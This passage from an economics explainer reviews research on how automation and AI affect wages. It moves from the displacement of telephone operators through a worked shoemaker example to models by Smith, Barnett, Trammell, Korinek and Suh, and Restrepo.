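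The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood.

| Operator's age at the start | Still an operator ten years later, where the city did not convert | Effect of conversion on that figure | Effect on having another job in the telephone industry |
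|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17 points | down 5 points | up 1 point |
| 21–25 | 25 points | down 7 points | up 0.5 points |
| 26 and over | 40 points | down 14 points | up 1.7 points |

(The first column of figures shows the percentage-point gap between operators and the similar women.) Many young operators would have left within ten years anyway, often when they married, so they had less to lose. Women over 26 were more likely to have made a career of the job. Because of conversion, 14 in every 100 of them lost that career, and fewer than two found another position in the industry. Operators in converted cities were also less likely to be working ten years later, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

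A survey that the US Women's Bureau published in 1933 shows what happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere. Ten of those worked in shops, eight in offices, seven on private switchboards and four in factories, and the rest included waitresses, nurses and beauticians. The other 27 operators, more than a third, had no new job. Many of those who had found work had first been unemployed, then accepted lower pay. The Depression must have made these outcomes worse, and 78 women is a small group, but the pattern agrees with the census records.

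Mechanical switching had only modest effects on prices and service, according to an earlier version of the study (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020). AT&T adopted it because manual switching was becoming too complicated and costly as the network grew. Part of the benefit may therefore have been avoiding higher call prices, but that would have done little for the operators who were replaced.

### Why buyers' gains do not repay the shoemaker

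Even when prices fall a long way, everyone who buys the product gains, but the few who made it lose. Suppose the shoemaker works 2,000 hours a year and sells 2,000 pairs to 1,000 customers, two pairs each. When the price drops from $20 to $1, the customers save $38 a year each, or $38,000 in total. The shoemaker moves to a job at $12 an hour, so yearly income falls from $40,000 to $24,000.

The town as a whole is $22,000 a year better off, but the shoemaker loses $16,000 a year and, like everyone else, saves $38 on shoes. Over the 20 years until retirement, the shoemaker loses $320,000 and saves $760. Customers could fully compensate the shoemaker by paying $16 each a year and still keep $22 of their savings, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

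A worker can also gain from automation in other trades, which is how most people have benefited from it. If a hundred other products also got cheaper, each saving the shoemaker $160 a year, the savings would offset the losses. These gains came too late for the handloom weavers, whose pay fell within about a decade, before most of the things they needed became cheap.

### When machines can do every trade

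The bottom rows of the shoemaker's table apply only if machines also make the other goods cheaply. In a footnote to his essay for AI Frontiers, Jones uses a shoemaker to argue that living standards could rise even under full automation, when machines can do every job more cheaply than people do today. The shoemaker earns much less per pair, but everything else is also cheap, so an hour's work may still buy a lot. Jones therefore worries less about absolute poverty in that world than about extreme inequality, because most of the income would go to the machines' owners.

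The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better than they are at everything. Suppose machines make shoes 20 times more cheaply than people do, and other goods 40 times more cheaply. The shoemaker can earn $1 an hour making shoes or 50 cents an hour making other goods. It therefore makes sense for the shoemaker to keep making shoes, where the machines' advantage is smallest, and buy other goods made by machines. An hour's work then buys twice as much as before, as the last row of the table shows.

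The economist Noah Smith makes a similar case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. In his example, a unit of computing power can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If computing is scarce enough for engineering to use all of it, a unit costs $2,000, and nobody will spend that on an appointment worth $1,000. The human doctor gets the work, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

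Smith claims only that good jobs are possible, though he says many readers took him to be promising them whatever happens. His argument has three premises.

**Machines stay scarce.** The doctor's job is safe because the AI is more valuable in other work. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that engineers have all they want and the rest goes to medicine. As AI appointments become common, their value drops from $1,000 to $100. A human appointment, a fifth as good, is then worth $20, so the doctor still has work but at a tenth of the pay. Smith replies that a richer society will always find valuable new uses for AI, which keeps its price up. He also doubts that computing can expand without limit, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

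**The machines' lead is uneven.** If machines were 20 times cheaper than people at everything, other goods would cost $1 and an hour's work would still buy one unit, so the shoemaker would gain nothing from trade. An uneven lead seems likely, since computers have long been far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at folding laundry, but the difference between tasks could shrink.

Only machines use computing power, but people and machines both need energy and land. Smith considers this competition the real danger, because owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel or food. He suggests that governments may have to limit how much land and energy data centres use.

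### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but thinks this does not guarantee that their wages will buy enough food. Both sides gain from trade, and someone can always find work by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

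His argument treats AI that can do any job as a huge increase in the number of workers. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and give the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. Suppose first that land does not matter, so c is 0, and that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI makes the labour force ten times larger while the number of factories, roads and tools stays the same, the wage falls by 60 percent, because 10^(−0.4) = 0.40. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its original level.

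Land cannot grow, however. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by 21 percent, and a millionfold increase lowers it by 75 percent. Better technology can make up for this if productivity rises by about 26 percent for every tenfold increase, which takes 12 years at an ordinary 2 percent a year. So Barnett's pessimism about land is justified only if expansion is extraordinarily fast or technical progress ends.

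He expects progress to end eventually. Productivity growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AI can do every job, before limited resources pull them down. The argument about land is therefore much more convincing for the distant future than for the next 20 years. The 20-year forecast depends mostly on AI spreading faster than factories and roads.

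Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor. When pay did not cover food, the population shrank, and the remaining workers became more valuable. That floor disappears if AI can do the same work, because wages can then fall to the cost of running the AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

The shoemaker could go hungry even if the price of everything except food fell by 98 percent. He earned $160 for eight hours' work before the machines and earns $8 afterwards. If gadgets cost 50 cents each, the day's pay buys 16 of them. But if a day's food still costs $10, because farms and data centres compete for the same land, he cannot buy enough food.

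Horses are the usual example of workers that machines replaced altogether. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, and Smith notes that feeding them had become cheaper. But horses needed space in towns and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. The price of hauling fell below the cost of keeping a horse, and horse numbers collapsed.

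Unlike horses, people can change trades, use new tools, own machines and vote. Smith thinks most governments would step in before AI's owners priced people out of food. Barnett forecasts only wages, and he says people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But none of this protects the wage itself. If a person's wage falls below the price of the food and land they need, it doesn't help that machines are worse at some jobs than at others.

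### Why full automation can raise or lower wages

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell explains why economic theory does not settle whether full automation would raise real wages. In almost every model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly shrink the labour share. The real wage depends on both, so it can rise or fall.

Three of his equations show how much depends on the details. In each, one unit of human labour works alongside a growing amount of machine work, M, and machines could produce everything without people.

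- **Machines help people a little:** output = (√M + √labour)²
- **Machines simply replace people:** output = M + labour
- **Machines replace people and crowd them:** output = √(M + labour)

| Machine work (M) | Wage if machines help a little | Wage if they simply replace people | Wage if they also crowd people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

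When M reaches 10,000, labour's share of income is about 1 percent in the first case, 0.01 percent in the second and 0.005 percent in the third. So labour's share can almost vanish whether the wage rises fiftyfold, as in the first case, or stays the same, as in the second.

A worker's wage need not fall when a robot can do the same job for a few cents of electricity. If that electricity can now produce valuable goods, it becomes valuable itself, and the person's work need not lose any of its worth. Wages fall in this case only if a growing economy runs short of something, such as land. Trammell says that people without an economics background tend to miss this when they ask who would still hire the person.

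Wages can fall even when some machines complement people and nothing is scarce, though economists tend to assume otherwise. Suppose some capital goes into robots that work alone and the rest into tools that people use. When robots get better, investors move money from tools to robots. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that uses people, Trammell's equations imply that making robots 100 times more productive would cut the wage to a tenth of its previous level, unless people's own technology improved tenfold. This is a slower version of what happened in the IMF model of robots, where the economy ran short of ordinary equipment.

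Wages also depend on what a robot costs. In another of Trammell's examples, a robot can do exactly what a person does, and people and robots use the same kinds of equipment. Firms then buy both until each worker, human or robot, has equipment worth a fixed fraction of a robot's cost (half, if capital earns a third of income). Suppose workers had $100,000 of equipment each before robots. If a robot costs $200,000, they still have $100,000 each and the wage does not change. If it costs $20,000, they end up with $10,000 each, and the wage falls by 54 percent, because 0.1^(1/3) = 0.46. Jones's advice to hope that AI beats people by a mile can therefore fail once no tasks need people, though it works while some still do.

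### Korinek and Suh: the last task

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models the transition to full automation, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every task people can. The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over more difficult tasks, and people concentrate on what is left. Because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the unautomated ones limit production, and people earn a lot for doing them.

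Wages in this model rise at first, and the end of the process can be abrupt. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of machines, the highest possible wage is

wage = base wage ÷ (share of tasks that only people can do)²

With 10 percent of tasks left to people, the wage could reach 100 times the base wage, and with 1 percent left it could reach 10,000 times. Once machines can do every task, the wage drops to the base wage. Human labor is no longer a bottleneck, so an hour of work earns only what a unit of capital earns for doing the same thing.

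In practice the number of machines is limited, so wages peak earlier and at a lower level. In one example the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and collapse before the end. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the final wage is 64 percent below today's. Output meanwhile grows 18 percent a year, so the labour share falls towards zero.

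Wages can recover if machines still cannot do some tasks. In a simulation where AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse, then begin to grow again after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce relative to them. A society could also create such a tail by reserving work such as judging or the priesthood for people. But if production also needs a mineral or another resource in fixed supply, wages end up tied to the return on capital even with a long tail, because the fixed supply limits how much capital anyone will build.

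The size of the final drop is the weakest part of the model. The collapse when the last bottleneck disappears is better founded than the figure of 64 percent, which depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does exactly as much of any task as a worker does. Trammell also objects to how Korinek and Suh move from today's economy to one where machines fully replace people. They hold one parameter at its present value, and he says that fixing a different one would be just as reasonable and could lead to any wage at all.

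### Restrepo: the price of the computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what sets the wage after that point. In his model AI can do any work with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay then settles at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker:

wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the worker's job

Suppose a machine needs 5 units of computing to make a pair of shoes and 2.5 units to make one unit of other goods. If computing costs 20 cents a unit, shoes sell for $1 and other goods for 50 cents, so a shoemaker who makes one pair an hour can buy two units of other goods with an hour's wage. If computing gets ten times cheaper, the wage drops to 10 cents and other goods drop to 5 cents, so an hour's wage still buys two units. The price of computing cancels out, and the real wage depends only on the ratio 5 ÷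 2.5. Better algorithms for making shoes, however, would lower the shoemaker's real wage. If a machine could make a pair with 1 unit of computing, an hour's wage would buy only 0.4 units of other goods.

This weakens Smith's first premise. He expects the value of computing to keep rising as society gets richer, and wages to rise with it. In Restrepo's model, wages and the real price of computing both settle at constant levels while output keeps growing. Even workers in jobs that no firm automates earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise a firm would automate their jobs.

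The labour share falls to zero because computing grows without limit and the number of people does not. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take about 16 years to catch up. Human labour could therefore stay a large part of the total for some time, although counting a brain's operations is a very rough way to value someone's work.

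Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a representative group of workers left and rebuilt the old economy among themselves, without AI, they would earn their old wages, so they would stay only if the new economy paid them at least as much. The result resembles Caselli and Manning's theorem, and neither guarantees that wages in any particular trade won't fall. Restrepo's result also fails if production needs land or energy, because the group would have to bid against AI's owners for them.

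In Restrepo's proof, the economy "before" AGI has no computing power at all, so his result guarantees only that workers earn at least what they would without the machines. Wages can rise for decades and then collapse without violating that guarantee. This can happen in Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage is the same with full automation as with none.

He describes two ways to reach that point. If computing power is the bottleneck, firms automate each job only when they have enough of it to spare, and total wages rise smoothly. If algorithms are the bottleneck, firms already have plenty of computing power when a new method arrives, so they adopt it immediately and pay in the affected occupation can drop suddenly. Chips are scarce at the moment, which makes the smoother path more likely, but a method that needs very little computing power could still hit one occupation as suddenly as the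 dial telephone did.

### Handmade shoes

Unlike the shoemaker's customers so far, some buyers care who made what they buy, and a worker who sells to them does not have to match the machine's price. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell considers whether such tastes could keep the labour share high after machines can do everything else. As in his ballerina example, most spending could go to people once everyone had all the machine-made things they wanted.

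He doubts this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical objects. People and governments may also spend without limit on contests such as lawsuits and wars, where success depends on having more than the other side. Americans can already pay for human performance, but wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of national output.

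Time is a further obstacle, because a concert takes an evening that the listener could spend on something else, and machines may make the alternatives much better. Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero for these reasons, but he takes no position on whether real wages will rise. In the simplest models they rise, because machines will be better at some things than at others, but he thinks they could fall to zero. For example, a customer can wear only one pair of shoes at a time, and if the machine's pair is far more comfortable, customers may not take the handmade pair even for free.
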